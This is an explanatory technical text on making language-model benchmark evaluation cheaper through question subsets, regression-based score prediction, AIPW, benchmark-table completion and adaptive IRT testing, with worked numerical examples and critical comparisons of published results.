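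### Auditing questions and running them

An evaluator pays once to audit a fixed set of questions but pays to run them again for every new model. An audit takes many more requests per question, however. BenchMarker, the auditing tool by Balepur and colleagues, uses a web search and up to 26 requests to language models for each question, 19 of them to check the writing rules. Testing a model normally takes one request per question.

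At current prices, this is affordable. If GPT-6.2 Sol checks the writing rules, reading 1,000 tokens and writing 100 each time, a check costs 0.3 cents, and the 228,000 checks for a 12,000-question test cost $684. If Sol also reasons for 1,000 tokens before each decision, the bill rises to about $3,000. One web search per question, at OpenAI's price of $10 per thousand, would add $120, plus the cost of reading the results. The writing checks cost about as much as one run of the test with long reasoning, but at least 88 times as much as running Sol with short replies.

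Human review can easily cost more than the judges. If the judges flag a tenth of the questions in a 12,000-question benchmark and an expert spends five minutes on each flagged question, the review takes 100 hours.

Removing the flawed questions lowers later bills only in proportion to the number removed, if they use about as many tokens as the others. If an evaluator deletes 1,200 of the 12,000 questions, each run of GPT-6.2 Astra with long reasoning costs $387 less, so the savings cover the cost of the basic writing checks after two runs. Repairing the questions instead would save nothing, and deleting 1,200 questions at random would save the same amount as deleting the flawed ones, without an audit.

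A strict filter could save more but would make the accuracy estimate less precise. If the audited sample is typical of the whole test, deleting every MMLU question with two or more writing errors would cut the bill by about 64% but raise the standard error at 80% accuracy from 0.3 to 0.6 points.

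## Estimating a score from fewer questions

Running a tenth of a test's questions costs about a tenth as much as running them all. At OpenAI's November 2026 prices, one run of GPT-6.2 Astra with long reasoning on a 12,000-question test would cost $387 instead of $3,869. The evaluator then has to estimate what the model would have scored on the whole test.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, divide this task into two stages. The evaluator starts with the marks of some source models, which have already answered all N questions. Stage 1 is to choose a subset of n questions. Stage 2 is to fit a function f that turns a model's marks on the subset into an estimate of its full score:

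f(marks on the n chosen questions) ≈ average mark on all N questions.

A new model answers only the subset, and the function estimates the score it would have gotten on the full benchmark, including the effect of any wrong answer keys. Even a perfect prediction would therefore reproduce the benchmark's flaws and its standard error.

The source models' answers can be free if they are already public. Bowyer and colleagues took theirs from two public collections, the Open LLM Leaderboard (448 models on seven benchmarks) and HELM Lite (about 80 models on six). But companies seldom publish their newest models' answers to individual questions, and collecting them by running 30 models as expensive as Astra through 12,000 questions would cost about $116,000.

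### Random subsets and Flash-HELM

The simplest method needs no source models. The evaluator draws n questions at random and reports the model's accuracy on them. If the model's accuracy on the full test is s, the standard error of the estimate is approximately

SE = √( s(1 − s)/n × (1 − n/N) ).

The last factor accounts for the subset being part of the test, so the error disappears when n reaches N. For a model that scores 80% on a 12,000-question test, the standard error is 4.0 points with 100 questions and 1.2 points with 1,000. Studies of subsets often report the mean absolute error instead, the average distance between the estimate and the true score. It is about 0.8 times the standard error, so in this example it is 3.2 points with 100 questions and 1.0 point with 1,000.

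In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (2024), Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues studied how few questions HELM needs to rank models. They drew the same number of questions from each part of a test, so that no subject dominated by chance. *Efficient Benchmarking*, a tutorial from Stanford CRFM, which runs HELM, lists the trade-off that Perlitz and colleagues found.

| Questions per test scenario | 95% range of a model's rank | Reduction in computing |
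|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±5 places | 400-fold |
| 20 | ±4 places | 200-fold |
| 50 | ±3 places | 80-fold |
| 200 | ±2 places | 20-fold |
| 1,000 | ±1 place | 4-fold |
| All | ±1 place | none |

These ranges are conservative. In the researchers' own experiments, no model moved by more than two places.

A range of four places matters little for a model in the middle of a long list, but a lot for one that might be first. Perlitz and colleagues therefore designed Flash-HELM to measure the highest-ranked models most precisely. A new model first answers a few questions from each scenario, which gives it a rough rank. The evaluation stops there if the rank is low; otherwise, the model answers more questions. The procedure often cut computing by a factor of 100 or more.

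They also found that removing a low-ranked model from HELM can change which model comes first. HELM ranks models by mean win rate, the share of its comparisons with other models that a model wins. Suppose three models rank A, B, C on three tests and B, C, A on two. B wins seven of its ten comparisons and A wins six, so B leads. Without C, A leads, because it beats B on three of the five tests. Running more questions would not prevent this, because it comes from how HELM combines the results.

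### Anchor Points, tinyBenchmarks and metabench

Random sampling makes no use of what the source models' answers show about the questions. If the same models always get two questions right, asking both adds little. Anchor Points, which Rajan Vivek and colleagues proposed in 2023, looks for such groups of questions. In the version for right-or-wrong marks, it works as follows:

1. Describe each question by the list of marks that the source models got on it.
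2. Sort the questions into n clusters with similar lists.
3. Take the question closest to the middle of each cluster as its anchor point.
4. Run the new model on the n anchor points, and weight each mark by the size of its cluster.

If ten questions form clusters of five, three and two, and the new model correctly answers the anchor points for the clusters of five and two, its estimated score is 70%. The method relies on the new model succeeding and failing on the same groups of questions as the source models did, which may not hold for a model trained for one subject.

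In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to make the clusters more reliable with item response theory (IRT). Their version of IRT allows a model to have several abilities and a question to require some more than others. They fitted it to the source models' answers and clustered the questions by their IRT values instead of their raw marks.

They also used IRT for the prediction. The new model's answers to the subset give an estimate of its abilities, and the IRT formula then gives its probability of success on each question it has not seen:

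estimate = (n/N) × accuracy on the subset + (1 − n/N) × average predicted probability on the other questions.

With 100 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, accuracy on the subset has a direct weight of only 0.7% in the estimate. The rest comes from the IRT model's predictions, so the estimate is unreliable if the model predicts poorly. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore average this estimate with the cluster estimate, giving the cluster estimate more weight when the IRT model's predictions have been less accurate.

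With 100 selected questions, the estimated MMLU score was off by less than 2 points on average for models that had just come out. Matching that accuracy with randomly chosen questions would take about 360 of them for a model that scores 65%. The researchers published 100-question versions of MMLU and several other tests.

Metabench, by Alex Kipnis and colleagues (2025), fits an IRT model, divides the source models' range of ability into n bands, and takes the most informative question for each band. A regression with smooth curves then predicts the full score. Metabench keeps 3% of the questions in six benchmarks (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, 2026). It needs many source models to fit the IRT model well, and Bowyer and colleagues found that it did poorly with 50 or fewer.

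### Choosing and predicting as a regression problem

Later work found that the prediction matters more than the choice of questions. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, including MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. One of them draws the subset at random and predicts the full score by ridge regression:

estimate = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ,

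where each x is the mark on one question. The method chooses the weights that fit the source models' scores best, with a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a regression with more questions than source models could fit their scores perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of them useless for a new model.

With 50 questions, this method reduced the average error by 37% compared with the plain average of a random subset. The main tinyBenchmarks method reduced it by 30%, although it selects its questions carefully. Choosing the best of 10,000 random subsets raised the reduction only to 42%.

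Bowyer and colleagues improved both stages. They treat every question as a possible predictor of the total score and choose among them with minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), a method that statisticians have used to pick out informative genes. It relies on mutual information, a measure of how much one result tells about another:

I(X, Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

Suppose there are four source models, A to D. If only A and B answer question 1 correctly, and only A and B answer question 2 correctly, the two questions have a mutual information of 1 bit, and a model's result on either question determines its result on the other. If only A and C answer question 3 correctly, its mutual information with question 1 is zero.

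The method defines a question's relevance as its mutual information with the total score, and selects the most relevant question first. At each later step, it calculates each remaining question's redundancy, which is its average mutual information with the questions already selected. It then adds the question with the highest ratio of relevance to redundancy, and continues until the subset has n questions.

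Bowyer and colleagues use kernel ridge regression for the prediction. Their version also accounts for pairs of questions through products such as x₁x₂, which is 1 only if the model answered both correctly. Answering two particular questions correctly may be more informative about a model than the two separate weights can express.

They tested the method on seven benchmarks with 30 source models and a tenth of the questions, or about 1,200 for MMLU-Pro and 54 for the smallest test. Its root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight, was 1.9 points, compared with 2.4 for tinyBenchmarks, 3.5 for the average of a random subset, and 4.9 for Anchor Points. Replacing the older methods' prediction step with kernel ridge regression improved them as well. With only 15 source models, mRMR could not identify the informative questions reliably, and tinyBenchmarks had smaller errors.

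A subset that predicts scores well can contain flawed questions. Mutual information measures the strength of a relationship but not its direction. If a wrong answer key makes strong models fail a question and weak ones pass, the question can still have high relevance, and the regression can give it a negative weight. A flawless question that every source model answers correctly has zero mutual information with everything, so mRMR has no basis for choosing it.

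### When the new model is better than every source model

In the comparisons so far, the source models and the new models came from the same mix of strong and weak ones. But developers usually test a new model because they expect it to be better than the old ones. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by using the bottom half of the models on each benchmark as source models and testing the methods on the top 30%.

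The next table gives the mean absolute error in points, averaged over the 19 benchmarks. AIPW is a method that Zhang and colleagues borrowed from other areas of statistics.

| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | 100 questions | 200 questions | Better models, 50 questions | 100 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subset, plain average | 4.8 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
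| Random subset, ridge regression | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, ridge regression | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks, combined estimate | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

The methods that were most accurate on similar models were the least accurate on better ones. For regression on a random subset, the error rose from 2.9 to 13.6 points. Quadrupling the number of questions lowered it only to 11.1, while the error of the plain average fell by more than half. An error that persists as the subset grows is mostly bias, meaning that the estimates consistently miss in one direction, rather than chance in which questions were drawn.

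In Zhang and colleagues' averages for similar models, the best method had an error of 2.7 points with 50 questions, lower than the 3.3 points for random sampling with 100. This contradicts their claim that no method beats random sampling with twice as many questions, even on similar models. The claim holds for better models, where random sampling had an error of 3.1 points with 100 questions and AIPW, the best method with 50, had an error of 4.0.

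Bowyer and colleagues found the same failure in their own method when they drew 30 source models from the bottom 70% or the bottom 50% and tested it on the top 30%, again with a tenth of the questions.

| Method | Error, similar models | Error, source models from bottom 70% | Error, source models from bottom 50% | Pairs in wrong order, similar models | Pairs in wrong order, bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
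| mRMR, kernel ridge regression | 1.9 | 8.6 | 11.4 | 8% | 24% |
| mRMR, ridge regression | 2.2 | 9.1 | 12.2 | 9% | 30% |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, kernel ridge regression | 2.3 | 8.5 | 11.2 | 10% | 20% |
| tinyBenchmarks | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 10% | 13% |
| Anchor Points | 4.9 | 10.1 | 11.7 | 13% | 16% |
| Random subset, plain average | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 12% | 12% |
| AIPW | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 12% | 12% |

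The errors are root-mean-square errors in points, and the last two columns follow from the published values of Kendall's τ. With source models from the bottom 70%, there is no gap between the models used for fitting and the models tested, yet the error of the best method more than quadrupled. The ranking also got worse. Estimates that were all 11 points too low would still rank the models correctly, but mRMR with kernel ridge regression put a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order.

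Unfamiliar model families were much less of a problem. When Bowyer and colleagues excluded a whole family, such as all the Qwen models, from the source models and then tested on that family, their method's error stayed at 1.9 points.

Part of the explanation is that a regression pulls its estimates towards the average of the source models. Suppose their true scores average 40%, with a standard deviation of 6 points, and a random subset of 50 questions adds noise of about 7 points. Among these models, a high score on the subset is often partly luck, so the best prediction moves only a fraction of the way from the average to the subset score. That fraction is the variance of the true scores divided by the total variance, 36 / (36 + 48), or 0.43. If a much better model has a true score of 70% and answers 70% of the subset correctly, the regression estimates its score as 40 + 0.43 × 30, or 53%.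 This is 17 points too low, whereas the plain average of its answers on the subset matches its true score.

The choice of questions can make this worse. A question that no source model could answer has no mutual information with their total scores, so mRMR does not favor it. A better model may gain its advantage on exactly these questions. Bowyer and colleagues warn that a model much better than the source models may get every question in the subset right, and they advise against using their subsets for such models.

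TinyBenchmarks loses less accuracy, probably because a model's IRT ability can be higher than that of any source model. The error of Anchor Points roughly doubled in one of the two studies and rose only slightly in the other. Bowyer and colleagues used 30 source models, whereas Zhang and colleagues used half of all the models, up to 224 per benchmark.

### Why AIPW holds up

AIPW stands for augmented inverse propensity weighting. The regression methods learn from the source models how marks on a subset relate to a full score, and then apply that relationship to a new model. AIPW fits a separate regression for each new model, and its data points are questions instead of models. It works in four steps:

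1. Draw n questions at random and run the new model on them.
2. Use these questions to fit a regression that predicts the new model's mark on a question from the source models' marks on it.
3. Predict the new model's mark on every question of the benchmark, including those in the subset.
4. Start from the plain average of the subset and correct it:

estimate = accuracy on the subset + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction on the other questions − average prediction on the subset).

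The correction removes some of the error caused by drawing an unusually easy or hard subset. Suppose a model correctly answers 84 of 100 questions drawn from a test of 10,000. If the predictions average 82% on the subset and 79% on the other questions, the subset was probably about three points too easy. The other questions make up 99% of the test, so the estimate becomes 84 − 0.99 × 3, or 81.0%.

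If every prediction were 20 points too low, the averages would be 62% and 59%, but the estimate would still be 81.0% because it depends only on the difference between them. If the regression had no predictive value and gave the same prediction for every question, the correction would be zero and the estimate would be the plain average. The correction therefore does little harm when the predictions are bad and reduces noise when they are good.

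AIPW lowers the variance of the estimate by a fraction of up to ρ² / (1 + n/N), where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual marks. If the subset is a small part of the test, a correlation of 0.7 cuts the typical error by about 29%, and a correlation of 0.5 cuts it by about 13%. With 50 questions, Zhang and colleagues measured reductions close to these, 30% for similar models and 13% for better ones. With 200 questions, the reduction for better models was only 2%, partly because several of their benchmarks have fewer than 600 questions.

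The advantage over random sampling is therefore small when a new model is better than the old ones. When Bowyer and colleagues used source models from the bottom half, the error was 3.6 points for AIPW and 3.8 for the plain average, with overlapping confidence intervals. An evaluator who already has the source models' answers loses nothing by using AIPW, but one who would have to pay for them would probably do better to spend the money on a larger random subset.

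### An error of two points and a gap of half a point

An average error of 2 points matters little when comparing models whose scores range from 30% to 90%. If two estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.9 points each, as in Bowyer and colleagues' best result, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Two models 10 points apart would almost never be ranked in the wrong order, and two models 5 points apart would be about 3% of the time.

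If two models are half a point apart, the estimates would put the worse one ahead 43% of the time, which is close to chance. Some of the error cancels if both models answer the same subset, but even if this halved the variance of the difference, the figure would still be 40%. The method achieves an error of 1.9 points on models similar to the source models, and new leaders often differ from those.

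A small average error is also easy to achieve on a saturated test. For a model that scores 95%, an estimate from 100 random questions has a mean absolute error of only 1.7 points. An evaluator who ran no questions and guessed 95% for each of the top three models on Vals AI's GPQA Diamond list would have an average error of about 0.3 points, but would learn nothing about how the models rank.

Small subsets also leave out most of the questions that still separate the top models. A random subset of 20 questions, a tenth of GPQA Diamond, has a 38% chance of containing none of the nine questions that the top model gets wrong, in which case the model scores 100%. Each question in the subset is worth 5 points, ten times the gap the evaluator wants to measure. Using the subset would save about $17 of the $19 that the full test costs with Gemini 4 Argon.

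Every method here estimates the full-test score, so the limits of that score also apply to the estimate. If the full test is too small to rank two models, even a perfect estimate of its score cannot rank them. Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 most informative questions ranked strong models better than the full set did, but they were not meant to reproduce the full score.

Subsets are most useful for large tests that developers run many times on similar models. For the Pythia checkpoints, a 100-question subset would reduce the 29.6 million answers needed for a 12,000-question test to about 246,000. Bowyer and colleagues have such uses in mind, including experiments on models other than the leading ones. A developer can fit the method to earlier training runs, and an error of 2 points is acceptable when checking whether a model has improved from 40% to 60%.

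### Predicting whole benchmarks

Evaluators can also save money by skipping entire tests. A model that does well on one science exam usually does well on another, so evaluators can estimate its missing scores from the known ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos, of Microsoft Research, did this with a program called BenchPress. It needs only total scores, which developers publish far more often than answers to individual questions.

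They collected public results for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores were available, or 23.3%. BenchPress first converts each score s, as a share of the maximum, to the logit scale, ln(s / (1 − s)), which stretches the differences near 0% and 100%. It then describes each model by two numbers, a and b, and each benchmark by two others, c and d, so that

converted score ≈ a × c + b × d.

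The program holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed and computes the models' numbers that best fit the known scores, then holds the models' numbers fixed and refits the benchmarks' numbers. It repeats these two steps until the numbers barely change, and can then use them to fill in every empty cell of the table.

The scores are so closely related that two numbers per model are enough to estimate them. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some known scores and tried to recover them, using two factors gave the smallest error. In parts of the table with no missing scores, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation between models.

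The median error on hidden scores was 4.6 points. The best five benchmarks for predicting the rest were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro, the programming contest site Codeforces and the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1, which together gave a median error of 3.93 points. A cheaper set of GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, MATH-500, the mathematics competition AIME 2026 and the programming test Aider Polyglot had a median error of 4.55 points.

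Half of the errors are larger than the median, and the researchers chose the five benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error. A stricter test predicted scores for 27 newer models, each from data that predated the model's release. With five known scores per model, the median error was 4.83 points. The loss of accuracy was much smaller than that of the regression methods on better models, though the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

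Some of the error comes from noise in the public scores, which no prediction method can remove. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeated runs can differ by 1 to 3 points, and that switching test programs can change a score by more than 5.

Like the small subsets, BenchPress has difficulty with close scores. Its predictions kept 92.1% of model pairs in the right order, but only with a margin of five points on the true scores. Five points is about the gap between first and 25th place on Vals AI's GPQA Diamond list. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also caution that a predictable benchmark can still be useful, because running it can show where a model fails or whether it has seen the questions before.

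*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) treats predicting a score from a few answers and filling in a table of scores as one problem. Its method compares models by the text of their stored responses, even if the models answered different questions. This would let evaluators use old results in which not every source model answered every question.

GPQA Diamond is in both of BenchPress's sets of five, although Vals AI has retired it as saturated. The cheaper set also includes MATH-500, which has a very high saturation index. A test that can't rank the leading models can still be very informative about where a model stands among all 84, because most of them are not at the ceiling. GPQA Diamond may also have been selected partly because so many developers report it.

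BenchPress will probably predict less accurately for the newest models. On the logit scale it uses, the standard error of a GPQA Diamond score is about 0.15 for a model at 60% and 0.33 for a model at 95%. Near the ceiling, one or two lucky answers can therefore noticeably change the predictions for all the other benchmarks.

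## Choosing questions to fit the model, and putting tests on one scale

A fixed subset gives every model the same questions, even though a question that separates two weak models is usually too easy to separate two strong ones. In adaptive testing, a program chooses each question based on the model's answers so far. Examiners have long used this method on people, and Hofmann and colleagues applied it to language models under the name Fluid Benchmarking.

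### How the program picks a question

The evaluator first needs a difficulty and a discrimination for every question. Hofmann and colleagues calculated them by fitting the two-parameter IRT model to the answers of 102 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, separately for each benchmark. These values stay fixed while a new model takes the test:

1. The program starts with an ability estimate of 0.
2. It gives the model the unused question with the highest item information at that estimate.
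3. It marks the answer and estimates the ability again from all the answers so far.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches a set number of questions or a set standard error.

The result is the final ability estimate. Accuracy would be misleading because a strong model gets harder questions than a weak one, and both may answer about half of their questions correctly.

After a single correct answer, the ability that best fits the data is infinitely high. The program avoids this by first assuming that abilities near the average are more likely than extreme ones, then combining that assumption with the answers.

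The next table follows an invented test with five questions. The starting assumption is that ability is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The last four columns show the information each unused question offers at the current ability estimate.

| Question | Difficulty | Discrimination | Ability 0 | Ability 0.52 | Ability 1.10 | Ability 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | used | used | used |
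| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.80 | used | used |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.49 | used |
| 4 | −1 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The program begins with question 1. The model answers correctly, and the estimate rises to 0.52. Question 2 is now the most informative, and another correct answer raises the estimate to 1.10. The model then gets question 3 wrong, which lowers the estimate to 1.00. Question 5 comes next. Its difficulty matches the estimate exactly, but it offers little information because its discrimination is low. After three answers the total information is 1.84, so the standard error is 1/√1.84, or 0.74. A useful test would need many more questions.

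If a test stops once it reaches a target precision, its length depends on the model. In one demonstration on HellaSwag, Hofmann and colleagues stopped the test when the standard error fell below the average ability gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. This took about 20 questions at the start of a model's training and more than 80 midway through.

In adaptive testing, an evaluator also cannot send all the questions at once, because the program needs each answer before it can choose the next question. At Gemini 4 Argon's speed on GPQA Diamond, 100 questions asked one at a time would take nearly three hours. Two models may also receive different questions, which limits how far an evaluator can compare them question by question.

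### Results on models in training

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six open models with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, using 61 to 94 checkpoints of each. The six benchmarks were MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC Challenge, GSM8K, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles. This gave 2,802 combinations of checkpoint and benchmark.

They used three measures of quality. Rank distance is the number of places between a model's estimated rank on one benchmark and its rank by accuracy on another that tests the same skill, such as MMLU and ARC Challenge. Variation describes how much a score jumps about between checkpoints. For scores x₁ to xₙ it is

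variation = n/(n − 1) × Σ|xₜ₊₁ − xₜ| / |xₙ − x₁|.

A steadily rising curve has a variation of about 1. Monotonicity is the rank correlation between the order of the checkpoints and their scores, and it equals 1 if every checkpoint scores higher than the one before.

| Method | Questions | Rank distance | Variation | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random questions | 100 | 16.9 | 19.8 | 0.64 |
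| IRT ability from random questions | 100 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 0.71 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 100 | 8.7 | 6.1 | 0.85 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 500 | 8.3 | 4.9 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy on the full benchmark | all | 9.1 | 23.8 | 0.85 |

The second row separates the effects of the method's two parts. Most of the improvement in rank distance comes from replacing accuracy with an IRT ability, and most of the drop in variation comes from choosing the questions adaptively.

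The average variation is easily distorted. It is higher for accuracy on the full benchmark (23.8) than for accuracy on 500 random questions (10.2), although a longer test contains less chance error. This is probably because the measure divides by the net change in score, which produces huge values for a model that hardly improves on a benchmark. With 100 questions, Fluid Benchmarking reduced variation from 3.8 to 2.0 on HellaSwag and from 49.7 to 6.3 on MMLU, where the accuracy of some models stays close to chance. It was better than random sampling on all six benchmarks.

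### Rising scores and saturation

Hofmann and colleagues measure saturation by monotonicity, reasoning that a benchmark has not saturated if scores on it keep rising as training continues. Their main example is OLMo2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 500 HellaSwag questions. Over the last 30% of training, its accuracy on random questions fluctuated around the same level, while its ability estimate from adaptive questions kept rising. Over the whole run, monotonicity was 0.91 for accuracy and 0.99 for Fluid Benchmarking.

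This is useful to a developer who wants to know whether more training still helps. It is weak evidence about saturation as Akhtar and colleagues define it, because monotonicity compares a model with earlier versions of itself. Five models could each improve steadily on a test and still finish with the same score. The models in the experiment were also small or mid-sized, and none was near the top of a leaderboard.

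Some of the gain comes from reduced sampling noise. Accuracy on the full benchmark has an average monotonicity of 0.85, the same as Fluid Benchmarking with 100 questions, so an evaluator could have gotten most of the improvement over 100 random questions by running the whole test. Adaptive testing achieves this with far fewer questions.

Choosing questions well also requires having suitable ones, but even the hardest questions in the benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues studied were too easy for the best models. For a model with an ability of 3, a question with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2 gives 7% of the information that a well-matched question would. An adaptive program could find the best of these easy questions, but it would need about 14 of them to get as much information as one question of the right difficulty gives.

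### Avoiding mislabelled questions

Fluid Benchmarking rarely uses questions with a wrong answer key, even though nobody has removed them. Hofmann and colleagues checked this with MMLU-Redux, in which reviewers marked label errors in MMLU questions. Tests of 100 questions contained an average of 0.75 known mislabelled questions with random sampling and 0.01 with Fluid Benchmarking. The reviewers checked only part of MMLU, so the true numbers are probably higher for both methods.

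Strong models tend to be marked wrong on such a question, so the IRT model gives it a low discrimination. Item information depends on the square of the discrimination, so the question provides little information and the program is unlikely to choose it.

Avoiding questions with wrong answer keys can explain only a small part of the method's advantage. One wrong key in a 100-question test can change accuracy by at most one point, and random samples had fewer than one wrong key on average. Most of the reduction in noise must come from choosing sound questions that have suitable difficulty and high discrimination.

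### Whether IRT makes scores noisier

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes IRT as a "false promise" for language models. The team trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random initialisation, so any difference between their scores is noise for a developer comparing training methods.

On HellaSwag, the standard deviation across the ten models rose from 0.21 points on the full benchmark to 2.06 with plain accuracy on the 100-question subset from tinyBenchmarks, and to 2.42 with the full IRT estimate. On ARC Challenge, it rose from 0.80 to 1.80 and 1.86, respectively. In a separate comparison of 70 finished models, the estimates from the subsets reversed up to 12% of the pairwise rankings, and more of the reversals involved the better models.

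The HellaSwag subset's small size could explain its noise, so the figures do not show that IRT caused it. The full test has about 100 times as many questions. If the differences between the ten models were independent from question to question, any subset this small would have about ten times the full test's standard deviation, or 2.1 points, which is almost exactly what Madaan and colleagues measured. They did not test random subsets of the same size.

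Hofmann and colleagues' results partly support the criticism. With 100 questions, variation between checkpoints was 30.5 for tinyBenchmarks and 19.8 for random sampling. Estimating ability from random questions also gave noisier results than plain accuracy on HellaSwag, GSM8K and WinoGrande, though it helped on the other three benchmarks. They reply that earlier methods used IRT without its main advantage, matching questions to each model. When the program chose questions adaptively, variation fell to 6.1.

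The two groups measured different kinds of noise. Hofmann and colleagues followed single training runs and did not repeat the comparison of ten models with different starting values. Their reply is convincing for tracking one run, but it does not show how reliably adaptive testing would compare two runs.

Madaan and colleagues found another problem that matters for new models. A question's discrimination among weaker models often differed from its discrimination among the 14 strongest. Some questions had zero discrimination among the weaker models, because all of them failed, but separated the stronger ones well. Others separated the weaker models but were too easy to separate the stronger ones.

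### Models better than any source model

A question that no source model answered correctly has no measurable upper limit on its difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues point out that all such questions in effect receive the same maximum difficulty. If a new model is better than every source model, the program quickly moves to these questions and cannot separate the hard ones from the far harder ones. They recommend refitting the IRT model regularly with answers from newer models.

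The protection against wrong keys may also fail here. If all 102 source models disagree with a wrong key, the question looks the same as a sound one that is too hard for all of them. Wrong keys can therefore be concentrated among the questions rated hardest, which an adaptive program would give to the strongest models. The average of 0.01 mislabelled questions does not rule this out, because it comes from models in training, most of which were within the range of the source models.

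Refitting requires full results from new and different source models. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, note that asking one model the same question repeatedly can reduce noise in its answers but does not add another test-taker. They propose using the probability a model gives to the correct option, where available, alongside right-or-wrong marks. In their simulations, adding models with known probabilities improved the question values more than adding the same number with only right-or-wrong marks. Models that reason at length before choosing an option do not provide this probability directly.

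### Adaptive tests of finished models

Later studies moved from checkpoints to finished models. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, fitted their IRT model to more than 3,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Their program, ATLAS, gives each model at least 30 questions and stops when the standard error reaches a target or after 500 questions. It picks each question at random from the five most informative, to avoid relying on one type of question.

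ATLAS needed an average of 30 to 89 questions per benchmark. On HellaSwag, ability estimates from 41 questions differed by an average of 0.157 from estimates using the whole bank of 5,600. This is precise enough to sort models into broad groups, but if abilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 0.157 near the middle would move a model about 190 places in a ranking of 3,000.

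The savings depend on the benchmark. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tried Fluid Benchmarking on six safety tests, two of them multiple-choice. They looked for the number of questions at which the ranking of ten held-out models reached a rank correlation of 0.90 with the ranking from the full test.

On WMDP-Bio, which tests biology knowledge relevant to weapons, Fluid Benchmarking needed 78 of 1,273 questions. On SafetyBench, random sampling reached 0.90 with about 556 of 11,435 questions, while Fluid Benchmarking was still at 0.82 after 3,000. Both tests had answers from only 29 models, including the ten held out, so a shortage of source models cannot fully explain the difference. Random sampling also did as well as adaptive testing on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

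Spagliardi and colleagues also report that ability estimates separate models near the ceiling. On one set of 1,000 hostile prompts, 67 of 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of this spread comes from the IRT scale, which stretches small differences near 100% along with their errors. A model with 95.7% safe answers has 43 failures and one with 99.9% has a single failure, so the ordinary scores already separate them clearly. On all six tests, the order by ability was almost the same as the order by score.

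A ranking program can deal with near-ties more directly by reporting them. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, test several models at once and calculate how likely it is that model i is better than model j:

P(θᵢ > θⱼ) = Φ( (θᵢ − θⱼ) / √(SEᵢ² + SEⱼ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Models with abilities of 1.3 and 1.0 and standard errors of 0.2 give a probability of 86%. To reach 97.5%, which corresponds to the usual 95% two-sided test, both models would need about 3.4 times as many questions. The program stops testing a pair once it is confident about the order, and otherwise reports a tie when the budget runs out. If one of the two models is cheaper to run, the program gives it more of the additional questions.

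The experiment used 21 models, including some from OpenAI and Google, on tasks such as summarising and translating, which were scored on a continuous scale. The program ranked four new models at a time using 2% of the possible questions. It reached an average Kendall's τ of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for random sampling with the same number of questions, and 99% of its high-confidence orderings were correct. Four models form six pairs, so a τ of 0.75 means that, on average, fewer than one pair per group was in the wrong order.

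The 2% excludes the full testing of the source models. Balkır and colleagues estimate that the savings make up for this testing after about 70 evaluations on the same dataset. They also left out one combination of task and scoring method because, as on a saturated test, the models' scores were too close together (all within 0.02) to give a meaningful ranking.

### Linking easy and hard benchmarks

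An evaluator who runs out of hard questions in one benchmark can use another. The difficulty is comparing models that took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this by applying the idea behind IRT to whole benchmarks. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D)).

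This is the two-parameter IRT formula, with the slope in place of a question's discrimination.

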